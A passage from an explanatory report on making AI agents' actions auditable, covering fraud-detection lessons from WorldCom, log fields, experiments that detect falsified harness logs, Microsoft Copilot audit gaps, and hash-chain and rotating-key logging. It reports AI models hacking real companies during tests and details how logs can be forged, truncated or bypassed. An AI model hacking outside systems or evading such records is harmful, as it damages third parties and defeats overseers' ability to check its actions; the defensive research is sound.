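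The auditors returned to the subject in late May 2002, a month after the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, resigned. On 29 May, an employee explained a gap between two spending reports as "prepaid capacity", a term they had apparently never heard. One of the auditors, Gene Morse, gained access to the computerized journal entries and soon found an entry from the first quarter of 2002, which was easy to spot because it was a very large, round number. Staff had recorded that quarter's $818 million in two entries of $718 million and $100 million.

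Sullivan asked the auditors to wait until the third quarter, but Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, went ahead. On 17 June she and a colleague questioned the accountant who had posted an entry, then the accountant's director, and then the controller, David Myers, who admitted he had no documents supporting the entries. WorldCom made the fraud public on 25 June, 27 days after the auditors first heard of prepaid capacity and about three years after the first false entries.

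Andersen had spent about 15,000 hours on the 2001 audit without finding any of this. It mostly tested WorldCom's controls and checked few transactions in detail. For capital spending, it picked approved construction projects and looked for their invoices. The false assets didn't belong to any project, so sampling projects could not have found them. Starting from the ledger and checking the documents behind each large entry would have exposed them. Andersen also used software that searched for unusual changes in the accounts, but Sullivan's entries were meant to prevent such changes, and they kept reported line costs at about 42% of revenue when the true figure typically exceeded 50%.

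WorldCom's managers altered documents before giving them to Andersen, the company's auditor, and repeatedly refused it access to the computerized ledger. Andersen accepted the refusals and did not tell the board's audit committee. In May 2002 a WorldCom operations director with full access, who had already noticed that some figures did not match, found the entries in about ten minutes. Andersen maintained that its work met professional standards and that WorldCom had withheld important information, according to Accounting Today's *WorldCom Fraud may be Largest in History*. Beresford and colleagues could not interview Andersen's staff or the main executives, so their account is incomplete.

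Many employees knew long before the auditors did. Each false entry made other records inconsistent, so staff in several departments had to adjust their databases and reports to match. Some refused to take part. After seeing a report that didn't include the $818 million, the director of general accounting emailed Myers, "Where do I sign my confession?" But nobody seems to have gone to internal audit before April 2002. Employees feared for their jobs, and some believed that internal audit answered to Sullivan.

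### Whether later review catches what live checks miss

These cases support the claim that later review finds misconduct that earlier checks missed. Every fraud in ACFE's study got past whatever controls the organization had. But the study does not count the frauds those controls stopped, so it cannot show which kind of check catches more.

A check at the time could also have caught most of these frauds. Examiners named a lack of controls as the main weakness in a third of cases, and overriding of controls in another 19%. At WorldCom, accounting software that rejected any large manual entry without supporting documents would have blocked the $560 million, though Sullivan's staff could probably have got around such a rule because his department ran the accounts. The internal auditors succeeded because they examined the entries without his consent, and a live check that he could not switch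 off might have succeeded earlier.

Later review could still reveal a pattern that a check on the first entry could not. An adjustment made after the end of a quarter can be legitimate, but a reviewer who compares several quarters can see that the adjustments kept coming, and that revenue adjustments were largest when sales had fallen furthest short of target.

Tips are the most common way frauds come to light, though they account for less than half of cases. Audits, management reviews, document examinations and reconciliations together exposed 40%, almost as many. A single case can also involve both a tip and an audit. WorldCom would probably be classed as a fraud found by internal audit, but the auditors learned from an employee what to look for.

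### What could take the place of a tip

Employees gave 55% of the tips in ACFE's study, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. Colleagues can notice things that never enter the accounts. Examiners recalled at least one behavioral warning sign in 84% of fraudsters, most often that they lived beyond their means. An AI agent has no lifestyle for colleagues to notice, and it may not need accomplices either. Sullivan depended on people in several departments, any of whom could have exposed the fraud, whereas one agent could make an entry and adjust every related report by itself.

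People outside the firm can still complain. A recipient of the March emails, for example, could ask why a confidential document had arrived. But victims often don't notice, or don't know whom to contact. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security tests. No complaint had led to the discovery, Digital Trends reported in *Claude went rogue during a test and broke into three real companies*. One model had uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems before its removal, according to Horne (2026), in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*. The evidence of the break-ins was already in Anthropic's own test transcripts, but a competitor's news prompted the company to review them. Anthropic began the review two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had hacked outside systems, as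 Alspach (2026) recounts in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*.

Other companies could do the same deliberately by searching their old transcripts whenever somebody reports a new kind of incident. This takes little work compared with reading every transcript, but it finds only misconduct that resembles what others have already found.

A mismatch between records could also serve as a tip. If the mail server recorded an email that is missing from the agent's log, a program can alert a person even if no one suspected the agent. This works only for actions that leave an independent record, and it would miss an email that appears in both records but should not have been sent.

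Firms could also ask agents to report on themselves or on each other. Confessions exposed only 1% of the human frauds, although people have reasons to keep quiet that may not apply to a model. An agent's report would be weak evidence, but it could still help investigators decide where to look.

Somebody must then act on the warning. In October 2000, WorldCom employees in Britain told Andersen's local team that headquarters had ordered a $33.6 million reduction in reserves without providing supporting documents. Andersen's American team asked WorldCom's senior managers about it and accepted their explanation. Alerts about an agent could fail in the same way if they go only to the team that deployed it.

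## Where an agent's actions are recorded, and how gaps are found

Comparing records can reveal an action missing from the agent's log, but only if another system recorded it. Many actions leave several records. When the agent in the March example sends an email, the model may write that it is about to do so, the harness logs the tool call, a program runs on the firm's computer, and the mail server delivers the message. Some firms also place a gateway, a server that every tool call must pass through, between the agent and its tools.

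| Where the record is | What it captures | What it misses | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | What the model wrote about its plans and results | Whatever the model left out or got wrong | The agent, while writing it |
| The harness's transcript | The model's replies, its tool calls and the results that came back | Actions outside the harness, and anything the harness discards | The firm, or an agent that can reach the files |
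| A gateway between agent and tools | Every request that passes through, including refused ones | Requests that take another route, and what the tool did afterwards | Whoever runs the gateway |
| The operating system | Programs that ran, files that changed | The purpose of the action, and its effects on other computers | The computer's administrator, sometimes including the agent |
| The system that receives the action | What took effect, such as a delivered email | Blocked attempts, and the reason for the action | That system's administrator |

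The agent's own account is often the only record of why it acted, but it is weak proof of what it did.

The harness has the fullest record of a run, but whether that record includes interrupted actions depends on when the harness writes each entry. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, proposes a logging design with one entry before each action, one after it, and one if it fails. If a harness writes only the entry afterwards and crashes halfway through a payment, its log has no record of the attempt. If it also writes an entry beforehand, a reviewer can find an attempt with no recorded outcome and ask the bank what happened.

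A gateway can store a record of each call before letting it through. The delay is small compared with the seconds a model often takes to write a reply. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action and writing a tamper-evident record before the action ran. But the gateway has no record of calls that go around it, so the firm must also close the other routes. Dai and colleagues did this for 84 of their test runs by confining each run to a private network whose only exit was their logging server, and no connection got out any other way.

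Operating-system records are most useful for agents that write and run code, because they show which programs ran and whether each one reported success. If an agent sends email through a web service, these records may show little more than an encrypted connection. The service's own record is then much better evidence, but it may not show whether the agent or an employee sent the message if the two share an account.

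These records rarely belong to one party. The agent's developer determines what the harness can capture, and the firm that deploys the agent decides what to keep and who may change it. When several agents pass work to one another, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to link their records so that a reviewer can follow a task from one agent to the next.

### What each entry has to contain

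An entry that says only "email sent" is nearly useless to the client. Each missing field leaves a particular question open.

| Field | Question that stays open without it |
|---|---|
| Identity of the agent and of the person it acted for | Who sent the email, and on whose behalf? |
| Authority, such as the number of an approval | Did someone with the right to approve it do so? |
| Tool | Did the agent send the email or only save a draft? |
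| Exact arguments | Did the approval cover this recipient and this attachment? |
| Result | Did the email go out, or did a filter block it? |
| Time | Did the approval come before the email? |
| Model and policy version | Which rules applied that day, and which model should an investigator test? |
| Identifier shared across records | Which entry on the mail server describes the same email? |

The recorded arguments can include a hash of an attachment instead of the whole file, because the hash is enough to check whether the file sent was the one somebody approved. Clock errors can make events appear in the wrong order. If one system records an approval at 10:02:11 and another records the delivery at 10:02:15, a five-second error could mean that the delivery came first.

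The formats that software developers already use don't cover all these fields. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring software. For a call to an agent, its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* always requires only the type of operation and the model's provider. The record should also include the agent's name, version and identifier, the model, and the conversation's identifier when they are available. The chat history is optional, and in one of OpenTelemetry's examples it contains the tool calls with their arguments and results. A firm that doesn't record the chat history might know which agent ran in March, which model it used and how long the run was, but not where the agent sent the email.

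Leaving the content out by default is reasonable, since it may be confidential and takes up space. The lack of a field for authority is harder to work around. TinyFish, a software vendor, points out that the conventions identify the program that ran but not who authorised it to act. A developer can look for a bug without knowing this, but the client's question depends on it. The conventions are still in development and may change.

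A draft standard on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) comes closer to what an auditor needs. Its minimum fields include the agent, the person it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the authorisation decision, the time and a shared identifier. But Zhao notes that the list omits the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. Even with a log that met the standard, an auditor could be unable to tell whether an approval to email the client's lawyer was used to email a newspaper.

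A related IETF draft would close this gap with two linked records. The first would commit to the exact request that somebody authorised, before the system sends it, and the second would commit to the request the system sent. If the recipient changed in between, the records would not match.

### Why a sealed log can still be incomplete

Suppose a log has five entries linked by a hash chain. If someone removes the third, the fourth no longer matches the entry before it, so a later check detects the removal. But if the harness never logged an email the agent sent, the chain is intact and the check doesn't detect the omission.

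Zhao extends the proof about the two versions of March to stronger seals, including signatures, hash chains and even checkpoints held by an outside party. If these cover only entries from the team under review, an omitted email changes none of them. Another IETF draft therefore requires records of agents' actions to be tamper-evident, to make omissions detectable, and to be verifiable without the agent operator's cooperation.

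Transcripts can be incomplete without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness that Dai and colleagues ran without modification, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection, so the transcript looks complete. In one set of 28 runs, 19 transcripts were missing replies, either for this reason or because the harness had rejected a tool call's argument.

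The rejected calls never ran, so they had no effects that are missing from the transcript. But they can still matter to a reviewer, for example when an agent tried to delete a database and failed. Of the 365 unaltered transcripts that the researchers compared with an outside record, 33 would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

### An experiment with 28 false logs

The same researchers used another coding harness, aider, for the 28 runs in which the harness falsified its own log without breaking the hash chain. In these runs, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on fourteen programming tasks, eight modelled on failures in real software and six taken from a standard set of bugs.

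In 14 runs, code the researchers had inserted into aider kept the model's first reply out of the log. In 14 others, the code added a closing paragraph that the model did not write, reporting that the agent had rerun the failing test and the whole test suite and that everything had passed.

During each run, the researchers kept a second log outside aider's control. A server between aider and the model copied every request and reply, and another recorder listed the programs that ran and the files that changed. A program then compared the two logs, flagging text missing from aider's log as an omission and text in aider's log that had never passed between aider and the model as a fabrication. It found all 14 omissions and all 14 fabrications.

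This was an easy test because the researchers knew in advance what was false. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before collecting any logs, then made small alterations to logs from three harnesses running OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The program found 64 of the 66 alterations. It reported no fabrications in the 84 unaltered logs, though it did find the replies that SWE-agent itself had dropped.

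The program at first raised many false alarms because even an honest log can differ from the copied traffic. Harnesses add some text of their own for legitimate reasons, and the last result of a run never goes back to the model, so it doesn't appear in the traffic. With only the exceptions the researchers had listed beforehand, the program flagged 37 of 115 honest logs from an earlier set of runs. After they extended the list, it flagged one. A firm that adopts the method would have to do similar work for each harness and repeat it whenever the log's format changes.

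The researchers also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to insert falsehoods that the program would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log succeeded. A stricter rule, which lets each sentence in the outside log confirm only one sentence in the harness's log, caught all 50 attempts in the next round but also flagged 2 of 21 honest logs from one harness.

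Copying the model's traffic is not enough if the harness also alters what the model receives. In another 14 runs, the researchers set a harness to change failing test results to passes before the model received them. The false results then appeared in both the harness's log and the copied traffic, so the two agreed. The operating system's record of the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to alter.

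This assumes that whoever runs the outside log is honest. A firm could rewrite both logs to match, but the model provider may keep its own copy of the model calls. For the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, the researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls, and all were identical to their own. A client who distrusts the firm could ask for the same comparison if the firm lets the provider release the data.

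The outside log needs at least 1.08 times as much storage as the logs it checks, and the researchers' version used 2.78 times as much. The tests covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes, so they don't show how well the comparison works for an agent that runs for days. An outside log of this kind also doesn't record what happened on other people's systems. It could show that the model output a request to send an email and that a program ran, but only the mail server can confirm delivery.

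### Matching the March emails across three logs

Zhao's full version of the email example shows how a reviewer can combine such records. The statement "a person approves every external email" is too vague to check because it doesn't specify a period, what counts as approval, or whose records to use as evidence. Zhao calls a claim auditable only if it specifies, before anyone looks at the evidence, the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

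The firm's revised claim is that in March, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm met version 3 of a policy called P-7. P-7 requires a signed-in person to first approve a grant, which is a stored permission that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment. The revised claim is narrower than the original promise because it leaves out emails without attachments. P-7 also lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. Zhao defends this by arguing that people who must confirm every action separately may start to approve without thinking.

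The agent's software keeps the agent log, an authorisation server records the grants, and a mail gateway logs every email that leaves the firm. A reviewer uses these records to check the claim that every relevant email complied with the policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one email broke the policy. It is supported if they show that the reviewer has every relevant email and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the reviewer has to name the missing record.

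The reviewer might start with the agent's settings, which allow email to any address and include an approval step. The settings show what the agent could do, not what it did in March, so the reviewer can't yet tell whether the claim is true. The logs contain much more information about what the agent did.

| Email | Agent log | Grant log | Mail gateway | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names a grant | A person approved this recipient and attachment four seconds before delivery | Delivered, with the same recipient and attachment | Met the policy |
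| tx-23 | Names no grant, only a confirmation in the chat window | No grant covers it | Delivered to a press address | Broke the policy |
| tx-31 | Names no grant and has no shared identifier | The firm lost this hour's log | Delivered | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

The reviewer matches the logs in both directions, as an auditor would. The reviewer finds the fourth email only through the test of completeness, by looking for each of the gateway's four deliveries in the agent log, which has three. The agent log is signed and its hash chain verifies even though an email is missing.

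The email to the press address is enough to contradict the claim. Somebody clicked "confirm", but the agent's own software recorded that click, and P-7 requires a grant from the authorisation server, whose log shows none. This verdict depends on the grant log being complete for the period in which someone could have approved the email, because otherwise the server may have issued a grant and lost the entry.

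A person may have approved tx-31 during the hour whose log the firm lost while moving its storage, so it would be wrong to report a violation. The reviewer should report the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

The fourth email looks more suspicious, but it might not be the agent's. An employee may have used the same account, in which case P-7 doesn't apply. Alternatively, the agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed the log, or the log may have dropped the entry. The reviewer could settle the question if the gateway also recorded which program sent each message.

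Without tx-23, the claim would be undecidable. To support it, the firm would need to recover the missing grant log, show that tx-31 had approval, and establish who sent the fourth email. Even then, the claim would be supported only if no external email could bypass the gateway.

Zhao's proofs assume that the team running the agent may leave out actions but never invents them, and that the authorisation server and the gateway are accurate and outside the team's control. A real firm may not meet these assumptions. Dai and colleagues showed that a harness can invent entries, although a team has little reason to invent a violation by its own agent. The assumption about control is more doubtful, because in the example other departments of the same firm run both servers. That does little to reassure a client who distrusts the firm. Zhao has also not tested whether real auditors would reach the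 right verdicts with this method.

### Microsoft's missing file names

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio was testing a product that relies on the audit log of Microsoft 365, Microsoft's office software. Microsoft's documentation tells customers that once they enable auditing, the system automatically logs their use of its AI assistant, Copilot. Normally, when a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log showed that Copilot had opened it for that user. Korman noticed that if the user also asked Copilot not to link to the file, the log did not show that Copilot had opened it, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

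In these cases, the log recorded the conversation with Copilot but not the name of the file, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025). Pistachio describes the log as empty, which is less precise. The gap is still serious, because an employee about to join a competitor could have had Copilot summarise confidential files without the log showing which ones. A file name could also be left out by accident, as happened to Korman.

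Korman reported the problem on 4 July. Microsoft rated it "important" and told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It declined to give the flaw a number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, first because customers did not need to install anything, and later because only flaws it rated "critical" qualified. Korman concedes that this follows Microsoft's policy. On 14 August, Microsoft told him that it had no plans to inform customers.

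Michael Bargury, co-founder of an AI security company, had described the gap at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, before Korman's report, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. Customers may therefore have had incomplete logs for a year or more, and some of the accesses may no longer be traceable. When Office 365 IT Pros repeated the test after the fix, with a prompt that told Copilot not to link to the file, the log listed the files correctly.

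A customer would have struggled to find this gap by matching records, because the audit log recorded Copilot's file reads only as Copilot events, with no separate file-access entries to compare them with. Reading is generally harder to check than sending or paying, because it changes nothing and no recipient can confirm it. For sensitive files, the storage system should therefore log every read itself, whichever program makes the request.

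Firms can also look for gaps by performing known actions and checking whether they appear in the log. The monitoring company Datadog did this in August 2025 with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog's researchers created an agent, changed its settings and waited 24 hours. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that four kinds of change left no entry, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. They included removing the agent's login requirement and switching off the log of its conversations. An attacker with editing rights could have done both, published the agent and extracted its data without leaving a record of the changes or the conversations.

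Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025, but in November Datadog found that two had stopped appearing reliably. In March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Firms therefore need to repeat such tests regularly, especially after software updates. These tests can show that a log misses a whole type of event, but they can't reveal that one past email is missing from it.

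## Hash chains and changing keys

Tests like Datadog's show whether an event reaches the log at all. Once an entry is there, a hash chain can expose later changes to it, because each hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || entry(i))

H is the hash function, entry(i) is the i-th entry in the log, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). Each later hash depends on the one before it, so the latest hash depends on every entry so far.

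### Three emails in a chain

The toy hash that turned "cole" into 165 can build a small chain. It started from a total of zero for "cole", but for each later entry it starts from the previous hash, which has the same effect as joining that hash and the new entry. Suppose the agent emails three recipients and the log stores only their names.

| Entry | Recipient | Starting total | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
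| 1 | cole | 0 | 165 |
| 2 | press | 165 | 902 |
| 3 | dana | 902 | 502 |

A reviewer checks the log by recalculating each hash and comparing it with the stored one. Someone who wants to hide the email to the press could try changing the log in several ways.

| Change to the file | Reviewer's result | Stored hash | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "press" with "paula" | 596 for entry 2 | 902 | Fails |
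| Also replace 902 with 596 | 76 for entry 3 | 502 | Fails |
| Delete entry 2 | 525 for "dana" | 502 | Fails |
| Swap entries 2 and 3 | 525 for "dana" | 502 | Fails |
| Replace "press" with "paula" and recompute the hashes of entries 2 and 3 | 596 and 76 | 596 and 76 | Passes |
| Delete entries 2 and 3 | 165 for entry 1 | 165 | Passes |

The recomputed chain passes because the formula contains no secret, and the shortened one because nothing in it shows how many entries should follow.

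Recomputing a long chain takes little time. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small software library that keeps hash-chained logs of AI-assisted work. At the speed measured in the paper, a forger could rebuild a chain of 100,000 entries in about four seconds. In a test, the library's check caught all 2,000 random edits, swaps, deletions and insertions, but the test did not include a forger who also recomputed the later hashes.

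In some designs, each entry stores only the hash of the entry before it, not its own. The final entry has no protection, because no later entry contains its hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* reports that a bare chain of this kind exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions tested in a 10,000-entry log, but missed them at the last position.

A message authentication code (MAC) is a fingerprint computed from the data and a secret key, so a forger without the key cannot recompute a valid one for a changed entry. But the machine that writes the log needs the key for every entry, so an intruder who takes over that machine can take the key and forge the log back to its first entry. A private signing key on the same machine has the same weakness.

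### Keys that change

In 1997, the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed that the logging machine replace its key at intervals and erase the old one. Each new key is a hash of the previous key. Nobody knows a practical way to reverse a good hash function, so an intruder who finds the current key can't work out earlier ones. The intruder therefore can't alter entries from before the break-in without detection, a property called forward integrity.

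Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, published in 1998, combined changing keys with a hash chain. A trusted machine somewhere else shares the first key, A(1), with the logging machine. For each entry, the logging machine then takes these steps:

1. It computes an encryption key from A(i) and encrypts the entry.
2. It computes h(i) from h(i−1) and the encrypted entry.
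3. It computes a MAC of h(i) with the key A(i), and stores the encrypted entry, h(i) and the MAC.
4. It computes the next key, A(i+1) = H(A(i)), and erases A(i) and the encryption key.

Suppose an intruder takes over the agent's computer just after the third email. The only key in memory is A(4). To replace "press" with "paula", the intruder needs a new MAC for the second entry, which requires A(2). The agent's computer has erased A(2), and the intruder can't compute it from A(4). The trusted machine still has A(1), so it can compute A(2) and detect a false MAC.

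The encryption also keeps old entries secret from the intruder. The trusted machine can give a reviewer the encryption keys for particular entries, which let the reviewer read those entries but not change them. The journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999), describes the method as needing little computation, since it mostly uses hashing and ordinary encryption.

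The scheme works only if the old keys are gone, and a backup or memory snapshot could preserve one. The scheme also doesn't protect against whoever holds the first key. If the firm in the email example runs both machines, it can compute every key and rewrite the whole log, so a client who distrusts the firm still needs outside checkpoints. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) adapts the method to public-key signatures, so that people can check a log without holding a secret that would let them forge it, but the firm would still hold the signing keys. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) acknowledges that in *NovaFabric*, a system that seals records of agent runs, whoever keeps the signing key can sign a false record that no later check detects.

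### Cutting off the end

In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logging machine registers each new log with the trusted machine, so an intruder who deletes the whole file cannot pretend it never existed. When the log is complete, the logging machine writes a closing entry and erases its last key. Nobody can then shorten the log unnoticed, because that would require a new closing entry earlier in the chain.

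A log that is still open is easier to shorten. If the intruder deletes the second and third emails, the first entry still has a valid hash and MAC. Unless the two machines have communicated recently, the trusted machine can't determine how many entries the log should contain. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* and consider it realistic, because the latest entries are the most likely to record the break-in. The intruder can't add valid entries to the shortened log, since the next one would need the erased key A(2). The log therefore stops growing, which would look suspicious on a busy computer but not on one that is often idle.

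Bellare and Yee's scheme closes each period with an entry that gives the number of entries in it. An intruder can delete the most recent counts along with the entries, and Ma and Tsudik class this scheme as vulnerable too. Their own solution replaces the separate MACs with a single tag for the whole log:

tag(i) = H(tag(i−1) || MAC(A(i), entry(i)))

After each step, the machine erases the old tag, the MAC and the key. After three emails it holds only tag(3). To cut the log back to the first email, the intruder needs tag(1), which the machine has erased and nobody can calculate from tag(3).

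The single tag also stops outside intruders from exploiting a shortcut in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme. For a quick answer, a reviewer can ask that scheme's trusted machine to check only the last MAC, which is supposed to authenticate the whole chain. But an intruder with the current key can change an old entry, recompute the hashes, and put a valid MAC on the last hash. The forgery goes undetected until the trusted machine checks every MAC separately.

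In Ma and Tsudik's shared-key version, a dishonest reviewer can still deceive the others, because all reviewers receive the starting key. The trusted machine eventually detects this by checking a second tag that only it can verify. Their public-key version avoids the problem but is much slower. On a laptop with a 1.73 GHz processor, the fastest variant took 5.6 milliseconds per entry and the slowest took 30. Checking 10,000 entries took between 21 seconds and five and a half minutes.

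A single tag also makes investigation harder, because if one entry out of a million has changed, the check fails for the whole log without showing where. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Nitro, a Linux logger that saves an encrypted copy of the tag from time to time. A reviewer can find the last saved copy that still matches and rely on everything before it. The copies must be encrypted because an intruder who could read one could cut the log back to that point and present the copy as the current tag. This attack works against an earlier logger, KennyLoggings.

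### What the keys cannot protect

Changing keys protect an entry only after the machine has sealed it. Many loggers queue events and process them a moment later, so an intruder who gains control in that moment can alter the queue. Nitro therefore seals each event immediately, inside the operating system's kernel. This works only if sealing is faster than the intruder's last step to full control. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, an intruder who gains control after the machine has written an entry but before it has replaced the key can forge that entry, but no earlier ones.

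Everything written after the break-in is unreliable. The intruder has the current key and can compute all later ones, and so can give false entries valid seals. If the intruder wipes the disk, the trusted machine can't detect the loss until it and the logging machine next communicate.

These limits are severe if the suspected intruder is the agent. An agent with full access to the computer that runs the harness, as in the experiments by Qin and colleagues, has effectively broken in from its first step and may be able to read the first key from memory. Changing keys are more useful for an agent that starts in a confined environment and escapes later, because the harness has already sealed the entries that led up to the escape.

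The usual answer is to put each entry out of the intruder's reach immediately. Schneier and Kelsey suggest write-once discs or paper, and mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. More recent systems use special hardware. HardLog sends critical events to a separate circuit board as they occur, and NoDrop uses a feature of Intel processors to isolate the memory that holds the log. Such systems can guarantee that no entry goes missing, but the computer often has to wait while they store each entry. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Nitro on average slowed programs less than a tenth as much as NoDrop did.

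A separate logging server is simpler for most firms. Schneier and Kelsey designed their scheme for machines that are often offline, such as electronic wallets, and noted that a constant, reliable connection would make it unnecessary. An agent that calls a model over the internet already needs a connection for every step, so its harness can send each entry to the server before carrying out the tool call. Changing keys can protect the entries that pile up on the local disk when the server is unavailable.

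### How fast sealed logging is

A logger that can't keep up either delays the agent or loses entries. Zhao and colleagues measured both effects on virtual machines with 36 processor cores, running each test 30 times. Seven stress tests, including a simulated mail server and the compilation of the Linux kernel, produced as many events as possible. With 16 threads, QuickLog2, an older tamper-evident logger, lost 31% of the log data in the compilation test and at least 90% in each of the other six. Nitro lost at most 2.2%.

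QuickLog2 also used between 16% and 895% as much processor time as the programs it recorded. Nitro reduced this overhead by a factor of 10 to 25 in the stress tests and by a factor of 2 to 10 with everyday software such as a web browser. The gain came largely from how Nitro divides work between processor cores and stores entries temporarily in memory. When the researchers added the same cryptography to eAudit, a fast logger without seals, its losses rose from under 5% to between 10% and 52%.

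These loggers record individual requests to the operating system, and a single agent command can cause thousands of requests. Logging only the agent's own steps takes far less work. *Proof of Execution* (2026) reports measurements for a gateway that decides whether to allow each action and seals a record of it.

| System | Test setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave, hash chain | 10,000 events on one 2.8 GHz core | 22 microseconds per event, or about 44,600 events per second |
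| Agent Flight Recorder, hash chain | 10,000 artificial events on an Apple computer, 30 runs | Median of 48 microseconds per event, against 20 for plain logging |
| Proof of Execution, gateway and seal | Prototype on one machine | 1.1 milliseconds to decide and 0.8 to seal |
| NovaFabric, central collection of sealed records | 314 machines in ten regions | At most 61.6 requests per second |

The relative slowdown depends on what else the system is doing. In *Proof of Execution*, the gateway and its records added 65.9% to the time of a minimal task but only 4.4% when many tasks ran at once. Both figures come from a small prototype and may not hold for real workloads.

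For logs of agents' steps, collecting records from many machines is a bigger obstacle than hashing them. A firm running 1,000 agents that each take a step every five seconds would produce 200 entries per second, less than 1% of what one core handled in Nakrani's test. If the firm uploaded every step as a separate request, the load would be more than three times NovaFabric's limit. NovaFabric lost no records in its test, but the slowest 1% of requests took at least 26.8 seconds. Seyedkazemi Ardebili attributes the limit to server processes that handled requests one at a time, not to a lack of computing power.

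### The Agent Audit Trail draft

Firms that want to exchange or compare such logs need a common format. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one to the IETF, but it is not a standard. The IETF's page for the March version lists it as an individual draft outside any of the organisation's publication streams, and the August version expires in February 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

The August version has twelve mandatory fields.

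| Field | What it contains | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| `record_id`, `parent_record_id` | Identifiers of this record and the one before it | Help to locate a gap, but a forger can rewrite them |
| `session_id` | Identifier of the run | Groups a run's records |
| `timestamp` | Time of the event, with its time zone | Only as reliable as the recorder's clock, since an outside timestamp is optional |
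| `agent_id`, `agent_version` | The agent and its software version | The model's name is optional, and no field identifies the person the agent acts for |
| `action_type` | One of seven types, such as a tool call or an error | Makes the log easy to search |
| `action_detail` | For a tool call, the tool's name and a hash of the arguments | Can confirm a suspected email but cannot reveal its recipient |
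| `outcome` | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated | "Success" can mean either that the action had permission or that it finished |
| `trust_level` | How thoroughly others have verified the agent's identity | Unrelated to whether the agent had authority for this action |
| `prev_hash` | SHA-256 hash of the whole previous record | Exposes simple changes, but not recomputation or a missing end |
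| `record_phase` | Whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action | Valuable if true, but the recorder's word is the only evidence |

The hashed arguments are the biggest problem for the client who asks about the March emails. To protect privacy, the draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log. A reviewer who already has the exact arguments of the email to the press can hash them and look for a match, but can't search the log for emails to newspapers. The firm would have to keep the arguments in a separate store, and the review would depend on that store as well.

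The draft's chain also has the weaknesses of a bare chain, because signatures are optional. If a firm does sign its records, the key does not change after each one, so an intruder who steals it can sign an entire false session. A closing record with a count of the entries would reveal that the end of a log was missing, but the draft only recommends one. If there is no closing record, monitoring software is supposed to add a substitute that attributes the ending to a crash. An intruder who cuts off the end of a log could therefore make it look like an ordinary failure.

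Other recommendations would close much of this gap, though a firm can follow the format without adopting them. Sharif advises firms to store a hash of each finished session in a separate append-only system. For agents whose identity an outside authority has confirmed, the draft also recommends a recorder independent of the agent.

The `record_phase` field, new in the August version, is meant to distinguish a check that could have stopped an action from a note made afterwards. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the draft requires a record before any action that sends a message or moves money. But a recorder can fill in the field wrongly. In the draft's example, a record marked as written before a sanctions check already includes the check's duration, 145 milliseconds.

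### When an honest log fails its check

A hash covers the exact characters of a record, not their meaning. If a program reads the payment of "500.00" in the draft's example and saves it as "500", the amount is the same but the hash is different, and the chain appears broken. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists similar causes, such as reordered fields or accented letters with more than one valid encoding. The draft therefore requires every program to convert a record to one standard form before hashing it.

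A standard form does not help when the fields change. Records in Sharif's March format have no `record_phase`, so a checker built for the August version must reject them, even though nobody has tampered with them. If the firm adds the missing field to its old records, their hashes change and the chain breaks.

Deleting a record for privacy reasons also breaks the chain. The draft replaces the record with a placeholder that contains the original hash and lets checkers accept the resulting mismatch, but elsewhere it has them flag any mismatch as tampering. Two programs that follow the draft could therefore give opposite results for the same log. Someone could also use the exception to hide an email by replacing its record with a placeholder, so a reviewer needs separate evidence of who ordered each deletion and why.

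False alarms of this kind make real ones easier to dismiss. Firms can avoid many of them by never rewriting old records, storing the format version in each record, and keeping the program that checks that version for as long as they keep the log.

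## Merkle trees and outside witnesses

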